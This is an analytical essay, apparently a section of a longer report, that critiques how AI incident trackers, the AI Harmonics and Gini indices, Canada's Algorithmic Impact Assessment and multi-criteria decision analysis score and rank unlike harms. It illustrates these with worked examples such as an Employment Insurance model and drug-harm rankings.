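The ten kinds of harm in the June export did not include psychological harm, one of three kinds since added to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* page. A ranking based on that export therefore has no category for distress. Dignitary harm has no category of its own either, though parts of it fall under civil rights, privacy and differential treatment.

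The scale runs from 1 to 5. MIT FutureTech, a research group, spelled out the levels for an expert survey that drew on the tracker's scale:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Differential treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None to noticeable bias |
| 2 Minor | Injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Clear to systemic discrimination |
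| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Widespread to institutionalised discrimination |
| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Systemic oppression to apartheid-like conditions |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Systemic oppression at global scale |

Simon Mylius, who developed the rating tool, explains in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (2025) that the scale is meant to measure severity only within each kind of harm. The expert survey, however, had experts use the highest level whenever a risk could cause several kinds of harm, which makes sense only if levels are comparable across kinds. Under that rule, a leak of two million people's data (level 4 for privacy) outranks a crash that kills 50 people (level 3 for physical harm).

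Treating different harms at the same level as equivalent implies odd exchange rates between casualties and money. At the top of level 3, 99 casualties correspond to $100 million, or about $1 million each. At the top of level 4, a million deaths correspond to $10 billion, or $10,000 each.

### A language model as rater

A language model assigns the ratings without routine human review. In the process Mylius describes, the model first summarises the reports and lists the harms. It then rates each harm using only that list, because commentary in the original articles had led to errors. If the model leaves a harm such as a humiliation off the list, it cannot rate that harm.

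In June 2026 the model was Claude Sonnet 4. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compared it and seven other models with two human experts on ten incidents. When the experts first rated severity separately, their agreement was only 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Several models agreed with the experts' later consensus at least that well.

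This is a low standard. The comparison is also uneven, since a consensus reached after discussion is probably a more stable reference than one expert's first impression. However, this type of measure can be low when nearly all the ratings are the same, so 0.31 may understate the experts' reliability. In earlier spot checks, Mylius found that roughly 20% of incidents may have a severity rating one or two points away from a human's, more often for kinds of harm that depend on wording than for those with numbers attached.

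The model may also rate the same harm as worse for some victims than for others. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) had language models choose between outcomes, then calculated from the choices how much of one outcome the models would trade for another. GPT-4o's choices implied that lives in the United States were worth much less than lives in China, and lives in China less than lives in Pakistan.

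These exchange rates are not stable. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models make choices both in isolation and as part of writing tasks such as a news article, a school essay or a Reddit post. Over more than 1.2 million decisions in two experiments, the models' broad ranking of outcome categories stayed the same, but the exchange rates between outcomes, including lives in different regions, shifted by a median factor of 2.47. An assessor therefore can't measure a model's exchange rate once and correct for it.

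Neither study asked models to rate incident reports. The tracker's physical scale depends on the number of casualties, so a model's preference about nationality could have little effect on the rating. It could have more effect when the model must decide whether discrimination is "clear" or "widespread". A direct test would change only the victims' nationality in a report and have the model rate it again.

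### AI Harmonics: an average in disguise

To turn ordinal ratings into a ranking, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025), in *AI Harmonics*, devised a score called AIH. For one kind of harm, they find the share of incidents at each severity level. They plot the cumulative share on the horizontal axis against the level, divided by the number of levels *M*, on the vertical axis. AIH is the area under the resulting line. Level *k* contributes a strip whose width is its share of incidents, *f*ₖ, and whose average height is (*k* − ½)/*M*, so:

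AIH = Σ *f*ₖ (*k* − ½)/*M* = (average level − ½)/*M*

AIH averages level numbers, which treats every step between levels as equal, although Vei and colleagues present it as free of assumptions about the distance between levels. They themselves prove that AIH is a linear function of the Criticality Index, a cyber risk measure that averages ranks.

As with other ordinal scores, spacing the levels differently can reverse the ranking. If ten incidents all have level 2 for one harm, while nine of them have level 1 and one has level 5 for another, the first harm ranks as worse, with an average of 2 against 1.4. If the levels instead count as 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, the second harm ranks as far worse, with an average of about 1,001 against 10. For money, the wider spacing is closer to the survey's definitions, in which most upper limits are a hundred times the previous one.

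The 2025 study used 816 expert annotations from another incident collection, the AIAAIC Repository, which recorded who suffered each harm. It had no severity ratings, so Vei and colleagues ranked nine groups of victims and used a group's rank as the severity. Artists ranked lowest at 1, workers had 5, vulnerable groups 7 and the general public 9, so a false rumour that misleads the public counts as more severe than a worker's death. Political and economic harm came first with an AIH of 0.85, ahead of physical and psychological harm at 0.73, and financial harm came last at 0.51.

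Vei and colleagues call the ordering illustrative and let users supply their own. When they tested other orderings, up to five random swaps of neighbouring groups hardly changed the ranking, but such swaps are small changes. Across all possible orderings, the score for political and economic harm ranged from 0.13 to 0.86. Reversing the ordering would replace each score with 1 minus that score, which would reverse the ranking.

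### What the Gini index measures

Giudici and colleagues applied AIH to the tracker's severity ratings, then combined the three pathways using the Gini index, which usually measures income inequality. The index is 0 when everyone has the same income and approaches 1 when one person has all of it. Here the five severity levels take the place of people, and the number of incidents at each level takes the place of income.

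For a single pathway, with *n* levels, counts *a*₁ to *a*ₙ and an average count *ā*, the index is:

*G* = Σᵢ Σⱼ |*a*ᵢ − *a*ⱼ| ÷ (2*n*²*ā*)

This example uses ten incidents and three invented harms. If all ten incidents are at one level, the differences between counts add up to 80, the average count is 2, and *G* = 80 ÷ (2 × 25 × 2) = 0.8.

| Harm | Incidents at levels 1 to 5 | AIH | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|
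| Always negligible | 10, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Always catastrophic | 0, 0, 0, 0, 10 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Evenly spread | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0.5 | 0 |

The Gini index is the same for a harm that is always trivial and one that is always catastrophic, because the formula uses the counts but ignores which severity level each count belongs to. Recoding or even reversing the scale doesn't change the result, which makes the index a poor measure of priority.

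Giudici and colleagues' "relative distance-Gini" extends this formula to three pathways by measuring the distance between levels across all three counts at once. The table below compares it with AIH for the direct pathway. That AIH calculation uses six levels, from 0 to 5, so the average rating is 6 × AIH − 0.5.

| Kind of harm | Direct AIH | Average direct rating | Distance-Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
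| Malicious content | 0.3588 | 1.65 | 0.3592 |
| Civil rights | 0.3162 | 1.40 | 0.3701 |
| Privacy | 0.3112 | 1.37 | 0.3784 |
| Financial | 0.3063 | 1.34 | 0.3909 |
| Differential treatment | 0.3047 | 1.33 | 0.3870 |
| Democracy | 0.2740 | 1.14 | 0.4196 |
| Physical | 0.2730 | 1.14 | 0.4377 |
| Property | 0.2595 | 1.06 | 0.4500 |
| Infrastructure | 0.2514 | 1.01 | 0.4592 |
| Environmental | 0.2499 | 1.00 | 0.4612 |

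The Gini ranking is the reverse of the AIH ranking, except that financial harm and differential treatment are swapped. A second index in the study, based on volume, gives the exact reverse of the AIH ranking.

Environmental harm comes first on both Gini indices because the database contains almost none of it. Nearly every incident is rated "negligible" for environmental harm on all three pathways. The distance-Gini would be 0.462 if every incident had the same rating on all three, and environmental harm scores 0.4612. According to an older version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's tracker page, only one incident had a direct environmental rating above "negligible". When a harm has more cases rated as serious, its ratings spread over more levels and its Gini index falls.

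Giudici and colleagues warn that a higher index does not by itself mean greater severity, prevalence or importance, but they suggest that the top categories may deserve closer examination when setting priorities. They attribute the difference between the rankings to AIH treating the pathways separately while the Gini indices combine them. That can't be the main reason, because environmental harm has an AIH of about 0.25 on every pathway.

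AIH at least points in the right direction, but it mixes severity with frequency. An incident unrelated to a particular harm usually counts as "negligible" (level 1), which lowers the average for that harm. If 50 of the 1,498 incidents each killed someone (level 3) and the rest caused no physical harm, the average physical rating would be 1.07. If 500 incidents involved highly offensive content (level 2), the average for malicious content would be 1.33. Two highly offensive incidents therefore raise an average as much as one fatal incident does.

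### What never reaches the database

Both rankings also depend on which incidents someone reported. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters between a harm and a database entry. Someone must be able to detect the harm, recognise AI as a cause, record it and report it. A database must then pick up the report, and the case must fit the database's definition. Because losses compound across the filters, 53% of one kind of incident reaches the database if 90% passes each filter, but less than 2% does if half passes each one.

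The filters favour sudden, dramatic events that are obviously linked to AI, such as a fatal self-driving car crash. A financial loss with a clear amount and an identifiable victim is also easier to report than a gradual disadvantage to a group. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. Nobody has the money to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone naming the pattern.

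*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) notes that two major databases define an incident as a single event, which tends to exclude harms that build up over months or years. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, makes the same point about emotional dependency. None of its records contains a child's own account, because every report came through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform. This makes dignitary harm especially easy to miss, since an outsider may not notice a humiliation unless the victim describes it.

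Humiliation sometimes makes the news. A chatbot's shocking reply can spread quickly on social media, and Mengesha and colleagues list such cases among the incidents most likely to be recorded. The database probably captures public insults fairly well and private ones badly. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) also found that the AI Incident Database relies almost exclusively on English-language media reports, and *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes that incident databases overrepresent large AI companies in English-speaking countries.

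Vei and colleagues tested how missing data affect AIH by randomly deleting up to 80% of their annotations. The highest and lowest categories stayed the same. Random deletion simulates a smaller database, but it doesn't test the effect of the real database missing some kinds of harm far more often than others.

### What incident records can inform

The number of recorded incidents depends on how many people use AI, how often it harms them and how often someone reports the harm. Mengesha and colleagues therefore recommend asking a narrow question about one harm and estimating use separately. If a harm doubles while use of the system triples, harm per use has fallen by a third. Such trends are more reliable than totals as long as reporting habits stay stable, but a few famous cases may change those habits.

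Records can also set a minimum for how much harm has occurred. In a case study of chatbots that encouraged or failed to discourage suicidal thoughts or self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues found 12 matching entries for 2025. Some entries summarised many cases, so they estimated that the 12 entries covered about 10,000 to 110,000 conversations. The tracker gives each entry one set of ratings, however many people it covers.

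Neither overall ranking would help a bank much in deciding what to fix in LoanLens. The bank would look for environmental damage if it followed one and malicious content if it followed the other, when the obvious danger is unfair treatment of applicants. It would learn more by searching the database for credit-scoring incidents and checking whether its own model could fail in the same way. Finding no such incidents would be weak evidence of safety, since these databases tend to miss harms like biased credit scores.

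## Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment: adding points across harms

Before a Canadian federal department automates a decision about someone's benefits or visa, officials must fill in a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The answers carry points, and the total puts the system in one of four levels, each with its own safeguards. The total combines points for harm to rights, health, finances and the environment, whereas FRIAct, the European method tried on LoanLens, scores each right separately. It also includes points for things that aren't harms, such as a link to another computer system.

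The assessment supports the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees government administration, issues the directive. It covers any technology that assists or replaces human judgement in a decision affecting legal rights, privileges or interests, whether or not the technology is AI.

### How the score works

The official guide, Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, last updated in May 2026, divides the risk questions into six areas.

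| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Total | 65 | 169 |

The impact questions cover harm to people and the environment, how long the effects of a decision last, and whether the department can reverse them. The data questions cover topics such as personal information, security classification and where the data come from. A system's level depends on the percentage of the 169 points it scores.

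Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover mitigation measures such as consultation, audit trails and privacy protection. A department that earns at least 80% of those points (62 or more) deducts 15% from its risk score. The deduction would move a system with 49 risk points from 29% to 24.6%, and so from Level II to Level I. With 61 mitigation points, the system would stay at Level II.

Under the guide, officials who don't know the answer to a question should choose the option with the lowest score. A department that has never studied how its system affects people's health therefore scores the same as one that has studied it and found no effect. This rewards departments for not studying harms, much as using the observed rate of harm rewards providers for running only a few tests.

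Officials at the Treasury Board Secretariat set the points by judging how important each question is relative to the others, according to Kaye's *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (August 2024), which is based partly on interviews with two of the officials. The points therefore already include the kind of weights that multi-criteria decision analysis has formal procedures for eliciting.

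### What each level requires

Some duties apply at every level. Before launch, a department must publish its assessment, test the data and model for bias, assess security risks and consult its lawyers. Once the system is running, the department must monitor the outcomes, tell people how to challenge a decision, report on how well the system works and keep the assessment up to date.

The other duties depend on the level. The table follows the April 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which the government has since partly revised.

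| Level | Score | Extra duties before launch | Extra duties in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, little to no impact | 0–25% | None | Publish a general explanation of common decisions |
| II, moderate | 26–50% | Review by at least one expert; analysis of effects by gender and other characteristics; documentation for staff | Notify people of the automation; explain each refusal to the person concerned |
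| III, high | 51–75% | As Level II, plus training courses, a plan for outages and approval by the department's top official | As Level II, plus publish how the system works; a human makes the final decision |
| IV, very high | 76–100% | As Level III, but with at least two experts, recurring training and approval by the Treasury Board | As Level III |

The requirements change most between Levels II and III. Systems at Levels I and II may decide without direct human involvement, but a human must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes the same requirement for the two highest levels. How much protection this gives is uncertain, since people tend to trust automated recommendations. Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, who helped to run the policy, raise this problem in *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*.

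No score leads to a ban. Even a system with all 169 points may go ahead if the Treasury Board approves it.

### The Employment Insurance model

Employment Insurance pays benefits to people who have lost their jobs. When new information about a claim arrives, an officer may have to recalculate the benefit. This creates about 300,000 tasks a year, and the number rose above 1.7 million during the pandemic. To reduce the backlog, the department trained a model to predict whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. It planned to close the cases where the model predicted no change and have officers concentrate on the rest.

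In Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, the model has 30 points and is at Level I. The points came from these answers:

| Questions | Points | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 18 | Personal information (4), several data sources (4), links to other IT systems (4) |
| Five harm questions | 5 | "Little to no impact" on each (1) |
| Rest of the impact section | 4 | Partial automation (2), reversible effects (1), brief effects (1) |
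| Project | 2 | Service would be slow without the system |
| Decision | 1 | Concerns social assistance |

The five harm questions cover rights and freedoms; equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy; health and well-being; economic interests; and the environment. Because the second question groups four values, a department that expects severe harm to dignity but no effect on privacy has to give one answer for both.

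After each harm question, officials must explain their answer. For rights, they wrote that the model would reduce the backlog, ease officers' workload and let them focus on important cases. They repeated this paragraph for the question on equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy, and in five other places on the form. They used a second paragraph about the backlog for both health and the environment. None of these four explanations mentions the harm the question is about.

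Only the economic answer describes something that could go wrong. The model identifies "no change" claims with 90% accuracy, and the worst case is that it marks a claim as "no change" when the person is owed more money. The form does not define accuracy. If it means that 90% of the closed cases needed no change, closing 100,000 cases would leave 10,000 people with either too little or too much benefit. The officials did not estimate the amounts, though the answer "little to no impact" depends on them.

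The department planned random checks by staff, and an officer would recalculate any claim that a claimant asked about. But Level I does not require the department to tell claimants about the model, so underpaid claimants may have no reason to ask.

A single different answer would also have changed the level. The 2024 edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which matches the department's form, has a maximum of 126 points, so the model's 30 points came to 23.8%. Officials had answered "no" when asked whether the clients, people claiming unemployment benefits, were particularly vulnerable. A "yes" is worth 3 points, according to *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024). That would have raised the total to 33, or 26.2%, and put the model at Level II. The department would then have needed an expert review, a notice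 to claimants and an analysis of effects on different groups. It had not done the group analysis on its data, and it had consulted nobody outside the federal government.

### How a severe harm gets diluted

The Employment Insurance form can also show how much one severe harm affects the total. The illustration below changes some harm answers from "little to no impact" to "very high impact" and keeps the department's other answers fixed. It assumes each of the three steps from the lowest answer to the highest adds one point, so the highest is worth 4.

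| Harms rated "very high" | Points | Share of 126 (2024) | Share of 169 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 23.8%, Level I | 17.8%, Level I |
| One | 33 | 26.2%, Level II | 19.5%, Level I |
| Four | 42 | 33.3%, Level II | 24.9%, Level I |
| Five | 45 | 35.7%, Level II | 26.6%, Level II |

Under the 2026 maximum, a model could have a very high impact on people's rights, dignity, health and finances and still be at Level I. It would need no expert review, and the department could use it to make decisions without human involvement. Even if all five harms were given the highest rating, the model would only reach Level II under either maximum.

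The 2026 column somewhat exaggerates the change since 2024, because the newer questionnaire has extra questions on which the model would also get points. If it scored the same share of the new points as of the old ones, it would start at about 40 points. Two harms rated "very high" would then be enough for Level II. One such harm would bring the total to 43 points, or 25.4%, which falls in a gap between the published bands for Levels I and II.

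The maximum scores show the same weakness without any assumption about single answers. The impact section is worth 52 points, or 31% of the total. A system with the worst answer to all 20 impact questions and no points elsewhere would be at Level II, while a system with no impact points and the maximum everywhere else would have 117 points, or 69%, and be at Level III. Neither system is realistic, but a scale meant to measure impact shouldn't rank the second one higher.

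The tool adds up its points, so it is a compensatory rule, and some of its trade-offs are strange. A system gets 4 points for creating barriers for people with disabilities, the same number the Employment Insurance model got for connecting to other IT systems. Under the assumption of one point per step, moving from the least to the greatest harm to dignity adds only 3 points.

Adding the points is a problem partly because some questions measure how severe a harm would be, while others cover warning signs, such as combining several data sources, that make errors or leaks more likely. FRIAct multiplies severity by likelihood, so a warning sign raises the score more when the possible harm is grave. In the Canadian assessment, a warning sign adds the same number of points however grave the harm, and many warning signs can add up to as many points as a severe harm.

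The dilution is probably milder in practice than in the illustration. Officials who expected a very high impact on health would probably also report that the stakes were high and the effects hard to reverse, which would add more points. But this depends on officials considering each question separately, and the repeated paragraphs in the Employment Insurance form suggest they don't always do that.

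The score can also contradict the directive's definitions. The directive defines a Level I decision as one that will likely have little to no impact on people's rights, health or economic interests, and a Level IV decision as one that will likely have very high impacts. An official using only these definitions would put a decision with four very high impacts at Level IV, or at least well above Level I.

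### The case for adding points

In an early paper, *The Government of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, the tool's designers said they expected impact assessments to support informed decisions, help institutions comply with the law, win public confidence and provide evidence of due diligence. None of these aims requires an exact measure of harm. Dawn Hall, an official Kaye interviewed, described the score as a way to match the strictness of the requirements to the level of risk.

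The total only has to sort systems into four groups, which is a more modest job than ranking harms. A department with a trivial system avoids expert reviews and ministerial approval. Every department answers the same questions, so it is harder to invent a convenient method, the "risk hacking" that worries scholars of the EU AI Act. The questionnaire is also quick to complete. Version 0.10.0 of the Government of Canada's online *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* had around 80 questions and took at least 35 minutes.

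Publication may be the assessment tool's greatest benefit. Anyone can read the Employment Insurance form and see that its explanation for dignity is about officers' workload. Immigration lawyers have used these documents to learn about systems that affect their clients. For example, the immigration department published a supporting analysis of a system that sorts work permit applications from young people. From it, Will Tao learned that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affected how the system categorised applicants. Tao, a lawyer who had criticised the assessment process, called that degree of disclosure "unheard of".

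However, the lawyers learned this from the written analysis, which a department could publish without adding up any points. The total is useful mainly because it triggers duties automatically, before anyone in the department can argue that the duties are unnecessary. The department still has discretion under the fixed questionnaire because it chooses the answers. In the Employment Insurance case, one debatable "no" was enough to determine the level.

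### What the form leaves out

*Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) criticises the tool for beginning with "seemingly subjective" yes-or-no questions, such as whether the stakes of the decision are very high, without letting officials explain their answers. The assessments also contain little about why a system might produce bad effects. Later versions have only slightly more room for explanation. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examined the assessment of a system that sorts visitor visa applications and found that only nine of the 65 risk questions call for a long answer.

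The visa system is at Level II overall, although the immigration department rated its effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". The department reasoned that the system can approve an applicant's eligibility but never refuse it. An officer makes every refusal and does not see the system's analysis. The visa and Employment Insurance systems received the same answer on rights but ended up at different levels because their other answers differed.

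Das and colleagues compared this assessment with Reddit posts by people going through the Canadian immigration system. Applicants compared waiting times and tried to work out why officers had refused them. One pregnant woman wanted her parents with her for the birth and feared that another refusal would hurt their future chances. Das and colleagues argue that waiting is itself a harm for people in this position and that the assessment does not adequately capture it.

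The posts are good evidence that delays and refusals hurt people, but weaker evidence that the sorting system caused the harm. Only about 5% of the posts collected were specifically about visitor visas, and Reddit users are not a representative sample of applicants. The system may shorten the average wait by approving simple cases quickly, but it could still leave people with complicated cases worse off relative to everyone else. A single rating for "individuals" would not show who gains and who loses.

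A larger set of disclosures, the register of 409 AI systems that the government published in November 2025, has similar gaps. Most of the systems are for internal use. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) found that the entries describe technical functions and efficiency but omit much of the human judgement and uncertainty in running the systems. The paper warns that such disclosure can become a show of compliance that gives the public no way to contest a decision. The register has no impact scores, so this criticism is about public disclosure in general, but it also applies to a form filled with repeated paragraphs.

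### Revisions to the scoring

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (Archived)*, an early version of the questionnaire, had around 57 questions. By 2024 the questionnaire had 85, including those on mitigation, and it now has 106. A review completed in 2023 added questions about the reasons for automation and the effects on people with disabilities.

Between the 2024 and 2026 versions, the maximum risk score rose by 43 points. The sections on the system and the algorithm together gained 26 points, while the impact section gained 10. The impact section's share of the total therefore fell slightly, from 33% to 31%, even though one aim of the revision was to assess impacts better. Adding questions gives a fuller picture of a system, but because the points are summed, it also reduces the influence of each existing answer unless officials raise that answer's points.

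Some proposals in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) would have dealt with problems in the Employment Insurance case. People would get notice of automation even at Level I, and a senior official would have to approve systems at Levels I and II. A new question would cover how badly the system affects people it wrongly includes or overlooks, which is the risk to an underpaid claimant.

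The same review proposed rewriting the descriptions of the four levels to match the questionnaire more closely. The Level I description would then also refer to the technology, the context and the sensitivity of the data. Changing the definitions this way would reduce their conflict with the scores, but a very severe harm could still end up at a low level.

The review also proposed a list of unacceptable uses, such as police action based only on a predicted probability of crime, and scoring people's social behaviour in ways that affect their ability to function in society. This list would be a threshold rule outside the questionnaire. A similar rule could be added to the questionnaire itself, so that any answer of "very high impact" put a system at Level III or above. One severe harm would then be enough to require a human decision. Officials would also have a stronger reason to avoid that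 answer, so the rule would work best if somebody outside the project checked the harm ratings.

### Whether assessments change deployments

There is little public evidence that an assessment has stopped or substantially changed a Canadian system. When Bitar and colleagues reviewed the directive, departments had published only five assessments, and the Treasury Board Secretariat had never disciplined anyone for breaking the rules. By August 2024, departments had published 22, almost half of them from the immigration department.

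The visa system partly illustrates what Level II adds. It had to undergo an expert review by the National Research Council, a federal research body. The reviewers praised the model's simplicity but suggested trying more complex models. The immigration department kept its decision trees because they were easier to explain. The review didn't change this design choice, but it put the reasons for it on record.

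The public record would probably miss many of the assessments that made a difference. Departments are supposed to complete the questionnaire at the start of design and again shortly before launch, and they publish the second version. If a team dropped a data source or kept a human in charge because of the first assessment, the published form would show only the improved system. If the team abandoned the project, there might be no published form at all. Publishing both versions would let readers see which answers changed, and whether the system changed or only its score.

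## Multi-criteria decision analysis: from drug harms to AI systems

Canadian officials set the points in their questionnaire by judging how important each question was. Multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) is a family of methods for making such judgements more carefully, and analysts who use it can check how much the result depends on them. According to *Quantitative analytical frameworks for benefit-risk assessment in health technology assessment*, the most common method in health decisions is value measurement, which combines an option's scores on every criterion into one number. Outranking methods compare options in pairs and may leave some of them unranked.

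### The additive model

In value measurement, an analyst lists the options and criteria, then measures each option on each criterion. A value function turns each measurement into a score, for example from 0 for the least harmful option to 100 for the most harmful. The function can be a straight line, so that every extra injury adds the same amount, or a curve. A city might use a curve if it decides that cutting a disabled resident's home care from 15 hours a week to 5 is much worse than cutting it from 40 to 30.

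The analyst then multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results:

*V*(*a*) = Σ *w*ᵢ *v*ᵢ(*a*)

Here *v*ᵢ(*a*) is the score of option *a* on criterion *i*, and the weights *w*ᵢ sum to 1. This rule is compensatory, meaning that a higher score on one criterion can offset a lower score on another, at a rate set by the weights.

### Why a weight needs a range

In swing weighting, assessors weight each criterion by how much the gap between the worst and best options on that criterion matters. People often choose weights by asking which criterion matters most, but that question is too vague to answer without knowing the size of the gaps. Safety matters more than money if the options differ by ten deaths and a few dollars, but perhaps not if they differ by one bruise and a million dollars.

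Suppose a city compares three ways of setting home care hours. The invented figures below are yearly totals, with harm scores in brackets.

| Option | Serious falls | Residents' spending on private care | Cuts without a hearing | Weighted harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | 10 (100) | $350,000 (50) | 0 (0) | 60 |
| Software | 5 (0) | $600,000 (100) | 150 (100) | 50 |
| Software with appeals | 8 (60) | $100,000 (0) | 30 (20) | 36 |

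To set the weights, officials imagine an option that is worst on everything, with 10 falls, $600,000 of spending and 150 cuts without a hearing. Allowed to improve one of these to its best level, they choose to reduce the falls from 10 to 5, and give that change 100 points. They judge eliminating the 150 cuts without a hearing to be 60% as valuable and saving residents $500,000 to be 40% as valuable, so these changes get 60 and 40 points. Dividing the points by their total of 200 gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With these weights, the software with appeals scores highest.

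Under these weights, one fall is as bad as 50 cuts without a hearing, or $250,000 of spending. Officials who find this absurd can revise their answers.

Now suppose the plain software prevents only one fall, so the three options have 10, 9 and 10 falls. The swing on falls is now a fifth of what it was, so it gets 20 points. The new weights are 0.17 for falls, 0.5 for hearings and 0.33 for spending.

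| Option | Harm with old weights | Harm with new weights |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | 60 | 33 |
| Software | 50 | 83 |
| Software with appeals | 56 | 27 |

If the officials keep the old weights, they buy the plain software, which ranks last under the new weights. A weight of 0.5 for a single fall would value it at $1.25 million, five times as much as before, even though nobody has changed their mind about how bad a fall is.

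### Ranking twenty drugs

The best-known attempt to rank unlike harms this way is *Drug harms in the UK* (2010), by David Nutt, Leslie King and Lawrence Phillips. Nutt and other members of the Independent Scientific Committee on Drugs, with two invited specialists, scored 20 drugs on 16 criteria at a one-day workshop. Nine criteria covered harm to users, such as death, dependence and lost relationships, and seven covered harm to others, such as crime, family troubles and economic cost.

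The panel gave the most harmful drug on each criterion a score of 100 and scored the others relative to it. They weighted the criteria by swing weighting, asking for each one how large the gap was between no harm and the most harmful drug, and how much that gap mattered. Harm to users received 46% of the weight and harm to others 54%.

| Drug | Harm to users (maximum 46) | Harm to others (maximum 54) | Total |
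|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 26 | 46 | 72 |
| Heroin | 34 | 21 | 55 |
| Crack cocaine | 37 | 17 | 54 |

Alcohol ranked first because of the harm it does to other people. Its first place doesn't depend on the exact weights, since on these figures crack would overtake it only if harm to users received more than about 69% of the weight.

Caulkins, Reuter and Coulson (2011), in *Basing drug scheduling decisions on scientific ranking of harmfulness*, argue that even a perfect ranking would not tell a government which drugs to ban. Governments choose between policies, such as legalizing cocaine or banning it, so they need to know how much harm would follow from each. Alcohol's high score does not show that banning it would help, and the American ban in the 1920s led to gang violence. Some of the harms, such as the cost of prisons, depend on the law as well as on the drug. Decisions about different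 drugs affect each other. A ban on every drug that scores above 40 would cover crack but not powder cocaine, which scored 27, although crack is easy to make from the powder.

They also doubt that the total measures anything definite. On their reading, the panel scored harm to users per person and most harm to others for society as a whole. Britain had about 8.5 million smokers and 50,000 users of GHB, a sedative, yet tobacco's total harm score was only about a third higher, at 26 compared with 19. The panel had judged the two drugs equally harmful to each user, so the difference in user numbers affected only the scores for harm to others.

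Another objection is that a weighted sum misses interactions between criteria, because it assumes that how much one criterion matters does not depend on the others. Caulkins and colleagues point out that an addictive substance with no ill effects would be like water, and a deadly one with no appeal would be like arsenic. Neither is much of a social problem, but a drug that is both addictive and deadly is a very large one.

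They recommend a table instead of a ranking. It would have a column for each kind of harm and at least two rows for each drug, one under the present law and one under a different law. Policymakers would then weigh the harms themselves.

Nutt replied that the model "ain't perfect but is nevertheless good enough to be useful". Medical Xpress' *Revisiting the David Nutt debate* (2011) describes this reply as a defence of an earlier ranking from 2007. He argued that politicians are used to such estimates because governments already reduce a drug's harms to a single point when they classify it. Caulkins and colleagues answered that if the public struggles with several dimensions, that is a hurdle to overcome.

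Nutt's reply is a good argument against classifying drugs by habit, as some governments do, because a transparent score is easier to criticise than a tradition, but it does not answer the point about choosing between policies. The two proposals are also more alike than the dispute suggests. The panel had to score 20 drugs on 16 criteria before it could weight the criteria, and that table of scores is most of what Caulkins and colleagues want, though it covers only harms under the laws then in force.

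### The ranking repeated in the United States

In *US drug policy does not align with experts' rankings of drug harms*, Broman and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with 17 experts, 19 drugs and 18 criteria. Phillips ran the two-day workshop. Fentanyl was rated most harmful, with a score of 90, followed by methamphetamine (84), crack (83), heroin (82) and alcohol (73). For the drugs on both lists, the correlation with the British scores was 0.87.

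That is strong agreement, though some of it may come from using the same facilitator and most of the same criteria. Alcohol's totals of 72 in Britain and 73 in the United States are not comparable, because a score of 100 on a criterion means the worst drug on that country's list, and the British list had no fentanyl.

The workshop is also relevant to the tobacco dispute. When some participants wanted to separate the harm to each user from the number of users, Phillips explained that experts in the earlier studies had considered both. Caulkins and colleagues had understood the British scores differently. If careful readers can't tell whether a score includes the number of people harmed, its weight is also hard to interpret.

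Broman and colleagues found a correlation of −0.26 between their scores and the drugs' legal classes, and concluded that US policy does not follow expert knowledge. Caulkins and colleagues had warned against treating such a mismatch as evidence of bad policy. The low scores for psychedelics, which are in the strictest class under US law, are still a good reason to ask what the law is for, but they don't show what would happen if the law changed.

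### Splitting, ranges and equal weights

Swing weighting works only if people can answer its questions consistently, and experiments suggest that they often can't.

Dividing a criterion into parts tends to increase its total weight. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement* (1988), Martin Weber, Franz Eisenführ and Detlof von Winterfeldt had people weight the same objectives in more and less detailed versions, and the detailed parts got more weight. This may have affected the US drug workshop. The British panel had counted criminal records and imprisonment under "loss of tangibles", along with lost income and housing. The American panel made legal consequences a separate criterion and added another for withdrawal, so harm to users had 11 criteria instead of 9. Almost every drug then scored higher for harm to users than for harm to others. The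 splitting may have contributed, but the panel was also scoring different drugs in a different country.

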